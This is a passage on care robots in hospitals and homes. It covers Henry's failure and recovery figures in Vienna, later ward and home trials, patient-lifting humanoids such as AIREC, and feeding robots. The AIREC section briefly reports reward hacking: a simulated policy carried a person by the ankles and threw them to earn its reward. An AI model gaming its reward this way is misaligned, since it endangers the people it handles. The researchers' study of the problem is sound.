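Nobody seems to have published how often a person has to rescue Moxi, but such figures exist for an older robot, Henry. In 2014 and 2015, Henry worked at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a long-term care hospital in Vienna, as part of STRANDS, the European research project whose maps and waypoints were used as examples earlier. The engineers logged how long Henry ran, what stopped it and how often it got going again. The hardware is more than ten years old, but few later projects have reported their robots' failures in as much detail.

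Most of the hospital's residents are older people with dementia or other cognitive impairments. The hospital has 350 beds and 465 employees, according to *Pflegeroboter aus Sicht der Geriatrie* ("Care robots from the perspective of geriatrics") (Gisinger, 2018). Henry could move freely around the ground floor, which was busy with people walking and using wheelchairs. The building also housed outpatient clinics, a café and a hairdresser. Henry guided visitors, showed the date, the menu and the news on a touchscreen, and led walking groups in physiotherapy.

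### A fixed map and a list of remedies

Henry relied on the fixed laser map, hand-placed waypoints and no-go zones described earlier. The waypoints form a graph, and the connections between them are called edges. Henry could run for 12 hours on one charge and then had to return to its charging station. If it got stuck on the way, the battery would run flat, which could end an otherwise successful run.

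Hawes and colleagues considered it impossible to write one navigation program that could handle everything a robot might meet over several weeks, so they gave their monitoring program a separate list of remedies for each type of failure. When Henry could find no path, it waited and tried again, clearing its temporary record of obstacles in case it still included someone who had since moved. If that failed, it reversed the way it had come, with the camera above its head turned backwards. As a last resort, it asked for help on its screen and through its loudspeaker until it was free.

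The robot had fewer ways to recover from two kinds of failure. After its bumper touched something, it could only ask for a push. When it got stuck on carpet, its software commanded higher motor speeds.

### How long the robots ran, and what stopped them

The project measured total system lifetime and autonomy percentage. Total system lifetime is the time until the robot fails and cannot recover, or until an expert has to step in unasked to do something that users on site could not easily do. A push from a passing visitor therefore did not end a run. Autonomy percentage is the share of the permitted working time, typically office hours, that the robot spent on tasks.

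Henry's longest run at the care hospital rose from 7 days 3 hours in 2014 to 15 days 6 hours in 2015, and its autonomy percentage rose from 38.8% to 53.5%. Its average run grew even more, from about 28 hours in 2014 (18 runs totalling 20 days 19 hours) to about five and a half days in 2015 (five runs). A sister robot with the same core software, which patrolled an office in England for a security company, ran for 28 days in 2015. The team had aimed for 15 days in 2014 and 30 in 2015, so it missed both targets, though the office robot came within two days of the second.

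Neither measure covers service quality. An hour that Henry spent displaying the lunch menu in an empty corridor would count in full. The number of completed tasks at the hospital even fell, from 1,985 to 865, although Hawes and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the type of work, since an information session can take tens of minutes and a door check is quick.

In 2014, most runs ended because the project's own software crashed or locked up. There were seven runs in 2015, five at the hospital and two at the office. One ended because a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the team's software, and four because of faults in other software or hardware, such as USB drivers, power cables or the network. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

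So only the decorator's intervention came from the robots' surroundings. The count is this low largely because people nearby repeatedly freed the robots, and the team did not stop the clock when they did.

### Two recoveries in five

The recovery figures show how often the surroundings caused trouble, but they combine the hospital and the office in 2015, so there is no separate figure for Henry.

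| Failure | Remedy | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper contact | Ask for a push | 325 | 177 | 54% |
| No valid path | Wait, reverse, ask for help | 1,700 | 707 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Command higher motor speeds | 263 | 16 | 6% |
| All three | | 2,288 | 900 | 39% |

An attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. The rates therefore describe individual attempts, and one incident could include many. If every incident had eventually ended in one success, a blocked path would have taken 2.4 attempts on average (1,700/707), a bumper contact 1.8 and a carpet 16. These are rough estimates, because some series of attempts presumably never succeeded.

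The definition also counts a rescue as a success even if the robot got free, drove several metres and got stuck again two minutes later. The counts do not show how long each rescue took. A robot that stands in a doorway for ten minutes until somebody comes past is a nuisance, even when a push then frees it immediately.

The remedy for carpet failures is the clearest example of one that does not address the cause, since a carpet, unlike a person in the robot's way, stays where it is. Engineers had foreseen this type of failure and given it a name and its own remedy, but the remedy failed in 94% of attempts.

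Together, the two robots operated for about 62 days in 2015 and covered 67.7 km. They averaged 14 successful recoveries per robot per day. Nearly three of these followed a bumper contact and therefore needed a person. People must have rescued the robots more often than that, since requesting help was also a listed response to blocked paths.

### Depending on whoever is nearby

Asking for help makes sense when the stored data do not cover a situation, because a passer-by can easily see that a wheelchair is in the way. Often the robot needed very little help, and Gisinger mentions requests to push it a few centimetres further. But somebody has to notice the request, understand it and be able to push, and many of the people nearby at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit had dementia. In the walking groups, about six participants in ten tried to interact with Henry, but they needed guidance with its touchscreen.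 Some kept a finger on an icon, and others forgot what they had been about to do. A written request to move the robot is unlikely to have worked better with them.

The staff's view of the failures is also best known from the walking groups. For one month, Henry accompanied the groups twice a week, driving ahead and playing popular hiking songs. Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues (2016), in *Robot deployment in long-term care*, report that the therapists liked the effect on the residents. A restless woman stayed closer to the group because she could use the robot as a point of orientation, and the music helped one participant, who could no longer speak, to take part. But when the robot got stuck, the therapists found it more of a burden than a help, because they had to deal with it as well as a group of people with severe dementia.

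Gerling and colleagues compared the staff's complaints with the system logs, which let them distinguish problems that looked much the same from outside. In rare cases the robot stopped for good, for instance because an added computer lost power. At other times it only appeared to be stuck and drove on after a wait, which could be long. The software was then working as designed, but its designers had treated most obstacles as static, and in a busy corridor one person leaves the robot's path as the next one enters it.

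Staff also described the robot as threatening at times. Its software only required it to avoid collisions, so it could drive up very close to somebody or cut across the path a person meant to take. But according to Gisinger, the programmers gave safety special priority around such vulnerable people, so the robot quite often went into waiting mode or moved in fits and starts.

At the end of the project, the engineers were very satisfied that robots had worked for weeks outside the laboratory without technical supervision. The care professionals and users were disillusioned or disappointed, Gisinger writes, because they found many functions too clumsy or too slow. Both judgements fit the figures. A run of 15 days was a considerable achievement for a research robot in 2015, but it was little evidence of whether a therapist would want one in her group.

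### Learning where it gets stuck

Failures tended to happen in particular places. On the map of the English office, the successful recoveries were mostly clustered near doors and desks. The STRANDS system recorded whether the robot got through on each journey along an edge and how long it took, and used these records to learn to avoid spots where the robot kept getting stuck.

A program called FreMEn (Frequency Map Enhancement) then looked for regular rhythms in these records. Models of this kind describe the probability of getting through at time t as an average plus a sum of waves:

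p(t) = p₀ + Σ aₖ cos(2πt/Tₖ + φₖ)

p₀ is the long-run average. Each wave has a period Tₖ (such as a day or a week), a strength aₖ and a shift φₖ that determines when it peaks. A corridor that fills up every lunchtime gets a low probability at noon and a high one at 10 a.m.

To choose a route, the robot fed these probabilities into a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when actions can fail. It consists of states (here the waypoints), actions (the edges), a probability for each outcome of an action, and a cost, in this case time. Solving it gives the best next edge from every waypoint. In a simple version, the expected time V from a waypoint s to the destination is

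V(s) = min over edges [ d + p · V(s′) + (1 − p) · V(f) ]

where d is the time the edge takes, p the probability of getting through, s′ the waypoint at the other end and f the situation after a failure. The formula takes later stages into account, so the robot can turn down a fast first corridor if it leads to a door where it usually gets stuck.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Henry has to get from reception to the dining room. The short corridor takes 60 seconds and the back route takes 100. A failure on either route adds 180 seconds on average. At ten in the morning, Henry gets through the short corridor 95% of the time, so the expected time is 60 + 0.05 × 180 = 69 seconds. At noon, when residents are coming to lunch, he gets through only 60% of the time, and the expected time is 60 + 0.4 × 180 = 132 seconds. The back route works 98% of the time at any hour, so it takes about 104 seconds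 on average. Henry should therefore use the short corridor at ten and the back route at noon. The back route becomes the faster choice when the short corridor's success rate falls below about 76%.

This works without any engineer knowing about the lunchtime crowd. Unlike a fixed map, the stored data improve while the robot is in service. But the method depends on repetition. If a decorator puts up a ladder in the short corridor one morning and takes it away in the evening, the robot cannot predict the obstruction or learn anything useful from it afterwards.

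The robot may even learn the wrong thing. After 99 clear journeys and one failure, a simple count gives a success rate of 99%, which adds less than two seconds to the expected time and doesn't change the robot's route. After only three clear journeys and one failure, the estimate is 75% and the expected time is 105 seconds, so the robot starts taking the back route because of a ladder that is no longer there. Since it now avoids the corridor, it collects no evidence that would correct the mistake.

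STRANDS dealt with this problem explicitly in another task, in which Henry chose where and when to offer information. Its schedule mixed places where people had often used the screen with places for which the robot had little data. The number of successful interactions per day rose over the 2015 deployment, though there was no control group.

The robot recorded whether each journey succeeded and how long it took, but not what was in the way, so it would have recorded both a laundry trolley and a resident lying on the floor as a failed edge. It could also learn to avoid the carpet but not to cross it, which did not help when the resident's room was on the other side. It is unclear how much the method lengthened the runs, because the team had meanwhile repaired the software that caused most of the breakdowns in 2014.

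### Deployments since Henry

Ten years later, a robot in a Spanish hospital needed human help about as often as the one in Vienna. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) describes a TIAGo, a wheeled robot from the Barcelona company PAL Robotics, on a ward for older orthopaedic patients at El Carme in Badalona. The robot patrolled rooms staff had selected, looked for people on the floor and sent alerts to the nurses' phones. It was available day and night for five weeks, then for two more after a three-week break for repairs and holidays.

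The robot patrolled for 327.8 hours and covered 78.2 km. It raised 225 navigation alarms, an average of one every 87 minutes or 350 metres. Each alarm meant that the robot had failed to recover by itself and staff had to clear obstacles out of its way. Staff also pressed the emergency button 45 times, mostly to release the motors and push the robot back to its dock, and restarted the whole system 36 times.

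All 14 of the robot's fall alarms were false, and when three patients did fall, it was idle or in other rooms. It also failed to notice a staff member who lay down on the floor to test it. The closed-door alarm relied on an error-prone stored rule: the robot treated a door as closed if it found no path from the corridor to a point just inside the room. It would presumably have made the same judgment if a hoist was parked inside an open door. Nurses marked 40 of the 68 door alarms as false, although some of them had mixed up the buttons early on.

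Private homes are harder still, at least for localisation. Luperto, Romeo and colleagues (2022), in *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots*, tested robots in Italy and Spain in 2019 and 2020 and analysed 132 robot-weeks of data from ten homes. They chose homes without pets, rugs or stairs, which avoided the carpet problem. Even so, the robots lost their position 455 times in 13.9 km. Of 1,307 attempts to deliver a reminder, ask a question or have the resident step on the scales, 177 (13.5%) failed. These figures exclude four of the 14 participants, including one whose poor internet connection kept the robot from moving for almost the entire trial.

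During a trial in Italy, a robot woke a resident twice in one night because nobody else was there to help it. At midnight, a microphone mistakenly registered a call for help. The robot searched for the resident for about half an hour, but he was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. It then got stuck in a room because of a half-closed door, and woke him by asking aloud for help. He cancelled the call and went back to bed, leaving the robot where it was. Two hours later its battery was nearly empty, so it woke him again, and this time he took it back to its charger. The next day, technicians reconstructed the events from the logs and explained them to him, and he stayed in the trial.

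| Deployment | Distance | Event | Number | Per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, hospital and office, 2015 | 67.7 km | Successful recovery after bumper contact, with human help | 177 | 2.6 |
| El Carme, hospital ward | 78.2 km | Navigation alarm that needed staff | 225 | 2.9 |
| Ten private homes, 2019–2020 | 13.9 km | Lost position | 455 | 33 |

Robots may have improved even though the first two rates are similar. The STRANDS figure is a minimum, and the TIAGo went in and out of patients' rooms 7,656 times, which is probably harder than driving around a foyer. The homes cannot be ranked against either, because a robot may recover its position without anyone noticing.

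No counts are available for a nursing home near Barcelona, but *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, 2026) describes in detail the work behind a robot's apparent independence there. It covers the first seven weeks of a 2023 trial with Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen that was supposed to chat, give reminders and liven up the music session. Two roboticists spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining hall. After that, tables and chairs had to stay in their places, because even small changes could disrupt the robot's navigation. This was fairly easy, as the residents had assigned seats and fixed mealtimes.

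A caregiver did most of the remaining work. She typed the robot's side of conversations from a distance, rephrased residents' questions for it and dealt with frequent technical problems. The roboticists had to come back twice. One morning she switched the robot on and left the room to see what it would do without her. A few minutes later a colleague radioed her to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following somebody around the room and not responding to commands. By the end of the seven weeks it was switched off at the back of the hall most of the time.

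Ramirez-Nethersole concludes that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement of people, furniture and machine, not just the robot. Ramirez-Nethersole studied one robot in one home and does not claim that the conclusion applies to others, but it fits Henry well, whose 15-day run included every push from a bystander. Human help still needs to be counted, because an arrangement in which a visitor pushes the robot three times a day is very different from one that takes up a caregiver's morning.

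The nurses at El Carme may have kept using a robot that got stuck so often partly because they shared the work of helping it. According to *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, anyone on the shift could clear an obstacle or dismiss a false alarm, which took little time and did not interrupt the others. In the nursing home, one caregiver did most of this work, and when she was busy the robot did nothing for long periods. But the nurses at El Carme had also helped to choose their robot's task over several months, and they knew that researchers would return each week to ask how much they had used it.

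## Robots that lift, move and steady patients

A robot stuck in a corridor can usually stand there until somebody frees it, as the robots in Vienna and Badalona did, but if it is holding a patient, standing still may be the worst thing it can do. Neura's bed mover avoids this problem by carrying only empty beds. Engineers want other machines to turn patients in bed, sit them up, lift them into a wheelchair or steady them as they walk.

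### Why a body is harder to store than a corridor

Lifting a patient is less predictable than moving along a corridor, whose width stays the same from day to day and can be measured with a laser. A patient's weight is in her file, but the robot also needs to know how that weight will rest on its arms, which depends on her posture and muscle tone. A stiff person rises from the mattress in one piece, while a limp one folds at the waist or slides out sideways. After a stroke, one side may be limp and the other strong. A shoulder that turned easily yesterday may hurt today. The patient may also have a spasm or grab the bed rail during the lift, which suddenly changes how the load behaves.

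A resident's fear can also change a transfer. For *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies and its Implications for Human-Robot-Interaction*, Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues (2020) observed how staff in a German care home moved residents with hoists and standing aids, and one of the researchers worked there for two months. The sling hoist often made one resident with dementia scream and cry, though on her more responsive days staff could calm her by explaining each step in advance. Carers announced every lift in nearly the same words. They also raised residents' feet a little, almost in passing, to keep the residents' legs from catching on the footrest. An engineer who programmed a robot from the hoist's manual would probably leave out both habits.

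*CRAB-H* (2026), which proposes certifying healthcare robots task by task, gives an example list of conditions for a wheelchair transfer. The patient must weigh between 40 and 120 kg and be able to communicate consent. The wheelchair must be within 1.5 metres, there must be a clear radius of at least 1.8 metres, and there must be no emergency in the room. Nobody has tested the limits in this list. A robot could check most of these conditions before it starts, but some can change during the transfer. For example, a resident who agreed to the lift while lying down may want to stop once she is in the air.

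### One transfer, phase by phase

A robot moving a 70 kg woman from her bed to a wheelchair might first slide an arm under her neck and back. If the robot stops at this point, she is usually safe because the mattress still supports her, but she may panic if it leaves its arm there.

The robot then raises the patient's upper body. Halfway up, she is leaning on its hand, so the robot can stop safely only if its motors or brakes hold the hand in place. If stopping cuts the power and the arm goes slack, she falls back onto the bed and may hit her head on the rail. Once she is sitting on the edge of the mattress with her feet on the floor, she can wait for a while if her balance is good. If she is dizzy or cannot hold her trunk upright, she may slump forwards within seconds.

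If the patient can use her legs, the robot now helps her to stand. When she is upright, her weight acts close to her knees and her thigh muscles need little force. Halfway up, it may act 20 cm behind them. The muscles of both legs then have to supply a torque (turning force) of about 70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.2 m, or 137 newton metres, minus whatever the robot supplies. Many people with weak legs can manage that for a second on the way up, but stopping the robot there is unsafe because she would have to keep up the effort until somebody came.

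A patient carried by a robot doesn't need her legs to support her, but if the robot halts, its motors or brakes have to hold her for as long as the halt lasts. She can also slip while the robot's arms stay still. A pause is less of a problem in a sling hoist because the fabric surrounds and supports her without any effort on her part, though hanging in it may frighten her.

The robot then has to lower the patient into the wheelchair. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Into My Arms*, using a mannequin and AIREC, a humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo. The robot stops automatically when the torque or position error in a joint exceeds a limit. It stopped often during the lowering because the mannequin's weight and the precision needed to fit it into the chair pushed several joints close to their limits. The researchers could not overcome this problem directly. Stopping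 protects the robot's joints but would leave a real patient hanging above the seat. The robot can safely stop and let go only when the patient's hips are at the back of the seat and the chair's brakes are on.

### What can replace the stop

One alternative is controlled lowering, in which the robot lowers the woman back onto the bed if her hips are still over the mattress, or into the chair if they are above the seat. In between, there is nothing underneath her, so the chair should stand as close to the bed as possible. The lowering mechanism also has to work when the main software has crashed, as Henry's often did in Vienna in 2014. Even then, lowering is a stored response that suits only most cases, and it could injure her if her foot has slipped behind the footrest.

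A second option is to keep a carer in control, as with an ordinary hoist. She can see a trapped foot or feel the patient tense up, and reverse the movement. But she must be close enough to react. An expert operator tried to lift the same kind of mannequin remotely by moving a detailed puppet whose movements AIREC copied. Miller and colleagues report that the mannequin slipped under its own weight faster than the operator could correct the grip.

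Engineers can also limit how hard the robot pushes. Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention for Humanoid Robot Repositioning*, used a version of AIREC with adjustable stiffness. Moving its hand by 1 cm took a force of 3 newtons on the soft setting and 8 on the hard one. If a patient jerked 5 cm against the hand, it would therefore push back with about 15 newtons on the soft setting and 40 on the hard one. However, the researchers needed the hard setting for lifting, and their robot used it throughout the final tests.

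A robot that carries a 50 kg person has to push upwards with about 490 newtons, so a limit on total force would not stop it from pressing too hard on one spot. Spread over 1,000 square centimetres of forearm, this force is about half a newton per square centimetre. If one of the robot's fingers, with a contact area of 2 square centimetres, catches on the person's shoulder with only 30 newtons, the pressure is about 30 times as high. The robot would need sensors over much of its surface to distinguish this contact from normal lifting. Miller and colleagues consider such whole-body touch sensing essential for future versions.

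Building a machine with fewer movements also helps. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) describes a device with two powered movements that helps people stand up and can transfer patients with little mobility. Staff can adapt it by changing its force settings and rearranging its parts. AIREC has 35 movements to coordinate, so far more can go wrong during a transfer.

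### HoLLiE and the wheelchair

A German project shows how quickly a robot's task gets harder when it involves a patient's body. *HoLLiECares* (Schneider, Brünett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project adapted a two-armed robot called HoLLiE for hospital work. Walking practice after an operation usually takes two carers. One leads the patient, and the other follows with a wheelchair so that the patient can sit down at any time. As one of its tasks, HoLLiE was supposed to take over the wheelchair and stay close enough to catch a patient who fell backwards.

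| Task | Result | What the task added |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and steer the wheelchair | Worked | A firm grip on the handles |
| Plan a path for robot and chair together | Worked | A chair that cannot move sideways and needs room to turn |
| Push and steer it with a mannequin | Partly worked | Weight, which strained the arms in curves |
| Push it with a person | Did not work | Still more weight, and a passenger who can move |

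HoLLiE's planning program contained the wheelchair's shape and the arm movements needed for a tight curve, which was enough in simulation. On the ward, friction in the chair's front wheels made turning harder, and the mannequin's weight put strong sideways forces on the arms. The arms were rigid, and their control program did not use the force sensors' readings. Even a slightly uneven floor could jam the mechanism while the planner kept steering. The strain damaged the 3D-printed grippers, and the team ended the tests early to protect the arms.

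The stored data therefore included the wheelchair's path but not the forces along it, and the robot could not yield when those forces became too large. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the task needs a more specialised robot with compliant arms, which yield under pressure. They are less clear about what happened with a person in the chair. They say in one passage that they used a lighter mannequin instead of patients, but report in another that the test with a human did not work at all.

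In another task, HoLLiE was to accompany patients to examinations while they leaned on a padded forearm rest. The forearm rest worked, but the program that let patient and robot coordinate speed and direction ran only in simulation. The robot's arms were not built to hold a full body weight of about 80 kg, and the team set a limit of 20 kg for its tests. The robot could not have caught a fainting patient in time, because a body in free fall drops half a metre in about 0.3 seconds. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed everything would go as planned and did not account for patients who faint, refuse or walk away.

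### From Robear to AIREC

The best-known picture of a lifting robot shows Robear, a prototype with a bear's face that the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented in 2015. By 2023, according to MIT Technology Review, such machines had still not become a normal part of care homes or private homes. Robear's predecessors RI-MAN and RIBA could already carry people, but Miller and colleagues describe the Japanese humanoids of that period as only partly autonomous. They followed a stored path, while a carer did what the path did not cover, such as lifting the patient's legs and adjusting the movement to the patient's height.

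Researchers at Waseda are trying to remove that dependence. Miyake and colleagues first taught their robot to sit a mannequin up in bed. An operator recorded nine demonstrations at three bed heights, and a network learned from them to predict the next camera image, joint positions and torques. The robot sat the mannequin up in all 30 trials at the demonstrated heights and in 27 of 30 at new heights. An older network without the new attention mechanism failed every time, often because the robot's hand hit the mannequin's head.

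This is a good result for so few demonstrations, but the mannequin weighed only 8 kg. Three failures in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2% to 27%. If ten residents on a floor needed help to sit up twice a day, a rate of 10% would mean two failures a day.

In the 2026 experiments, the robot's policy learned a complete transfer from bed to wheelchair in simulation by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The researchers rewarded a simpler version mainly for getting the simulated person closer to the chair. Because nothing in the reward ruled it out, this version carried the person upside down by the ankles in one training run and threw the person into the air in two others.

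Miller and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for transport by a "gate":

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

Here d is the largest distance in metres between the robot's hands or lower arms and the matching points on the person's body, and k determines how sharply the reward falls as d increases. At 30 cm, the robot gets half the reward, and much further away it gets almost none, so throwing the person no longer earns a high reward. The researchers also gave the policy a rough path for the body to follow and chose contact points that they expected to be more comfortable, but the reward did not include a measure of pain.

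The real robot, AIREC, replayed movements recorded in the simulation, at a third of their original speed. It lifted a 15 kg mannequin from a hospital bed into a wheelchair without human intervention, which the researchers believe is a first for a humanoid. They had matched the simulated bed and chair to the real ones and loosely tied the mannequin's wrists and knees together. Even so, the same replay sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and they give no success rate. The robot did not adjust its movements to what the mannequin did, so the test does not show how the policy would respond to a patient who moved.

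During training in simulation, the researchers applied random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons to the person's chest, and the policy learned to hold the body more tightly. A tighter grip makes sense for a load that might slip, but it could be the wrong response to a sudden movement by a patient with a painful shoulder or fragile skin.

AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults. Its joints limit it to about 35 kg, less than the lightest patient in the range *CRAB-H* proposes. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre in front of the robot takes about 375 newton metres at the shoulder, including 25 kg for the arm itself, but the motors are rated at 220. Their figure corresponds to one shoulder carrying the whole person (75 × 10 × 0.5). If two arms shared the weight equally, each shoulder would still need about 250. Miller and colleagues regard this as an engineering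 problem, since stronger motors exist, and consider safety the more fundamental barrier, because a typical neural network can't guarantee that a small change in the situation won't cause a dangerous movement.

### When the mannequin is a person

Only a few of these tests have involved people. In *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues had the same type of robot turn a person from back to side, which carers do to prevent pressure sores. The robot located the joints with its cameras and calculated a movement for each body. It pushed the left knee first, then lifted the shoulder, because a mechanical model predicted that this order would need less force. It succeeded with all six mannequins, which differed in size and weight.

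The researchers then tested the robot on seven people between their twenties and their sixties. They compared pushing the knee and shoulder together with turning the knee 15 or 30 degrees before pushing the shoulder. Some participants reported pain when the robot pushed both at once, so the researchers dropped that version. In the other versions, the robot's fingers could still catch painfully on the shoulder, and one participant disliked that it pressed the shoulder down while turning it. These turns still counted as successes because the robot's makers had defined success as a completed turn, and tests on a mannequin could not reveal pain.

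The seven participants could say if they were in pain. Health professionals who took part said that patients who need frequent turning often have stiff, contracted joints or fragile skin. Some cannot speak, so a robot would have to recognise pain from their faces or tensed muscles, and those signs differ from person to person. According to Tuoi Tre News' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population*, Shigeki Sugano, who leads the AIREC project, does not expect the robot to be ready for care facilities until around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000).

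### Mobilisation robots on the ward

Hospitals already use simpler robots for mobilisation, the exercises that keep bedridden patients' muscles from wasting. Warmbein, Rathgeber and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 clinicians, researchers and developers from four European countries for *Barriers and facilitators in the implementation of mobilization robots in hospitals*. Most of the robots in the study trained patients after a stroke or an operation, some working on individual limbs and others on the whole body.

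Several of the barriers involve variation developers had not allowed for. Robots designed without clinical staff often could not adapt to different patients. One robot was too heavy for the floor of its room, and the hospital had to put plates under it. Others were too large for intensive care. Robotic therapy could take longer than ordinary therapy, and one project failed because the staff responsible for the robot got no extra time for it. A clinician said the hospital would never recover the cost.

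Interviewees also described devices that relieved staff of heavy work and let patients repeat a movement more times. Trying the robot on themselves helped nurses and therapists plan the training, because they then knew what it felt like. All 13 interviewees had worked with such robots for years, so the interviews don't cover hospitals that never considered buying one.

### Relief for carers

There is a strong case for lifting robots. Moving people between bed and chair is among the most physically hazardous tasks for care staff, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Patients may benefit too. Henry Evans, who has been unable to speak or move his limbs since a stroke in 2002, calls robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. Miller and colleagues quote him to support their view that people should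 not have to wait for a carer before they can get out of bed. They also argue that one humanoid could help with many tasks and go where a hoist cannot.

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), some caregivers associated robots that help patients into bed with safety, and felt that a machine could be less invasive than a person in physically sensitive situations. They were more worried about fully autonomous systems and wanted people to stay in charge.

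The sociologist Giulia De Togni doubts that robots will soon work by themselves in care. In a 2026 article in Asia Times, she describes a Tokyo laboratory where engineers had repeated a mannequin lift hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. In many of the demonstrations she saw, staff had cleared the floor, adjusted the lighting and stood by to step in, and some robots were partly or entirely remote-controlled. In real care, people move suddenly and their needs change from one moment to the next. Yet De Togni expects lifting aids to be among the technologies carers and patients are most likely to accept.

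Some evidence suggests that robots have helped Japanese nursing homes. Researchers used regional differences in subsidies to estimate the effect of adopting robots (summarised in Stanford University, 2026). They estimated that adoption raised the employment of care workers by 28% and made it easier to keep staff. This counts against the fear that homes buy robots to replace carers. But the estimate covers robot adoption as a whole, so it does not show how much lifting machines contributed.

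De Togni and the roboticists therefore agree that a machine should take the patient's weight, and differ mainly over how soon the carer can leave the room. The tests with AIREC give no reason to think she can leave yet. As long as she has to stay, a lifting robot can protect her back but saves her little time, so it can ease a shortage of carers mainly by reducing the number who leave because of injury.

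## Robots that feed people who cannot feed themselves

A feeding robot brings a fork or spoon to the face of somebody who may be unable to push it away. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, reports that 1.8 million Americans needed help with eating because of a disability in 2010. The man who first helped this University of Washington team design its robot had a spinal cord injury, and for a long time he let only his mother feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me". He died a few months before the planned trial in his home, and a friend with the same kind of injury took his place.

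Companies have sold feeding robots for decades. Obi, a small tabletop arm, scoops food along a stored path and stops at a stored point in front of the mouth. Nanavati and colleagues note that most of its competitors are no longer sold, perhaps because they relied too heavily on fixed movements, which led to dropped food and strained necks.

### One bite, step by step

The robot first has to find the next piece of food. Separate melon cubes are easy to find, but in a stew or a plate of noodles it is unclear where one bite ends and the next begins. *FLAIR*, by Jenamani, Sundaresan and colleagues, described a large gap between real meals and the uniform, carefully arranged plates that feeding robots could handle. With the Washington robot, the user chooses a piece by tapping it on a camera picture of the plate. A general-purpose program then offers three possible outlines of the piece, and the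 user picks one. The robot can therefore pick up a Brussels sprout without a stored model of one.

Next, the robot has to get the food onto the fork. A slice may slide away or fall off, but this usually does no harm, because the food stays on the plate. Picking up a piece that is too big to swallow is more dangerous. The Washington team avoids this by having somebody cut the meal into bite-sized pieces beforehand.

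The robot can also drop food while carrying it. This may only make a mess, as with a piece of melon, but spilled hot soup can burn someone.

The robot then has to choose when to approach. The person may still be chewing the previous bite, and an open mouth is an unreliable signal because people also open their mouths to speak and cough. *WAFFLE* (2025) tries to predict the right moment from wearable sensors, and *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) tries to predict it for people eating in company. Bad timing can be dangerous because someone who gasps after a cough can draw food into the airway (aspiration), which can cause choking or, later, pneumonia.

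Many feeding robots stop short of the mouth and let the person lean forward. People who cannot lean need the robot to put the food inside. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-armed research robot, the PR2, programmed to place the tip of the spoon 4 cm inside the mouth. The robot located the mouth with a camera before the first bite, then reused the stored position to save time unless the user pressed a button to have it measured again. If the user had turned to answer a visitor since the last measurement, the robot would have aimed at their cheek.

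A spasm can throw the head against the fork faster than the arm can retreat, so engineers also limit the force. The Washington robot stops moving toward the face when it measures more than 1 newton, about the weight of 100 grams, but it allows up to 50 newtons when skewering food.

Finally, the robot has to take the fork out of the person's mouth. The person may have taken only half the bite, clamped their teeth on the fork or started to cough while it was still in their mouth. Stopping would leave the fork there, so after an alarm the PR2 moved back to its starting position, keeping the spoon level. Pulling on a fork that someone is biting could also hurt them. A team in Barcelona attached its robot's spoon with a magnet so it comes off in a collision.

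### Learning to pick up unfamiliar food

An ordinary grocery shop stocks more than 40,000 products, so no training set can cover them all. In *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Gordon, Meng and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington started with a network that predicted from a picture of a piece of food how likely each of six fork movements was to pick it up. The movements combined three tilts of the fork with two orientations, parallel or perpendicular to the food. Collecting the network's training data had taken about 81 hours of supervision.

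When the researchers left banana out of the training data, the network did worse on it than a random choice among the six movements. Banana slices need a steeply angled fork or they slip off, and few of the other foods do. Adding more examples of other foods did not help, and it lowered the success rate for banana further.

Gordon and colleagues therefore let the robot keep learning while it worked. They treated the task as a contextual bandit, a problem named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler chooses among several levers with unknown chances of winning and learns only about the lever he pulls. Likewise, the robot learns whether the movement it tried worked, but not whether the other five would have. The context is the picture of the food, which helps the robot estimate each movement's chance of success before it chooses.

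The best of the methods they tested on a robot with prior training, LinUCB, gives each movement a score and chooses the highest:

score(a) = θₐ · φ + α √(φᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ φ)

φ is a list of numbers that the network extracts from the picture, and θₐ holds the weights learned so far for movement a. Their product is the estimated chance of success. The matrix Aₐ records the pictures for which the robot has already tried the movement. The square root measures uncertainty, which is large when the robot has seldom tried the movement on similar food, and α sets how much this uncertainty counts.

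For a single kind of food, and with invented settings, the estimate becomes successes / (tries + 1) and the bonus 0.5 / √(tries + 1). The score is their sum. Suppose the robot has tried an upright fork on banana 15 times and succeeded three times. The upright fork scores 0.19 + 0.13, or about 0.31. A tilted fork that the robot has never tried scores 0 + 0.5, so the robot tries that next. If the attempt succeeds, the tilted fork's score rises to 0.85. If it fails, the score falls to 0.35, which is still higher than the upright fork's, so the robot tries the tilted fork again instead of giving up on a good movement after one unlucky attempt.

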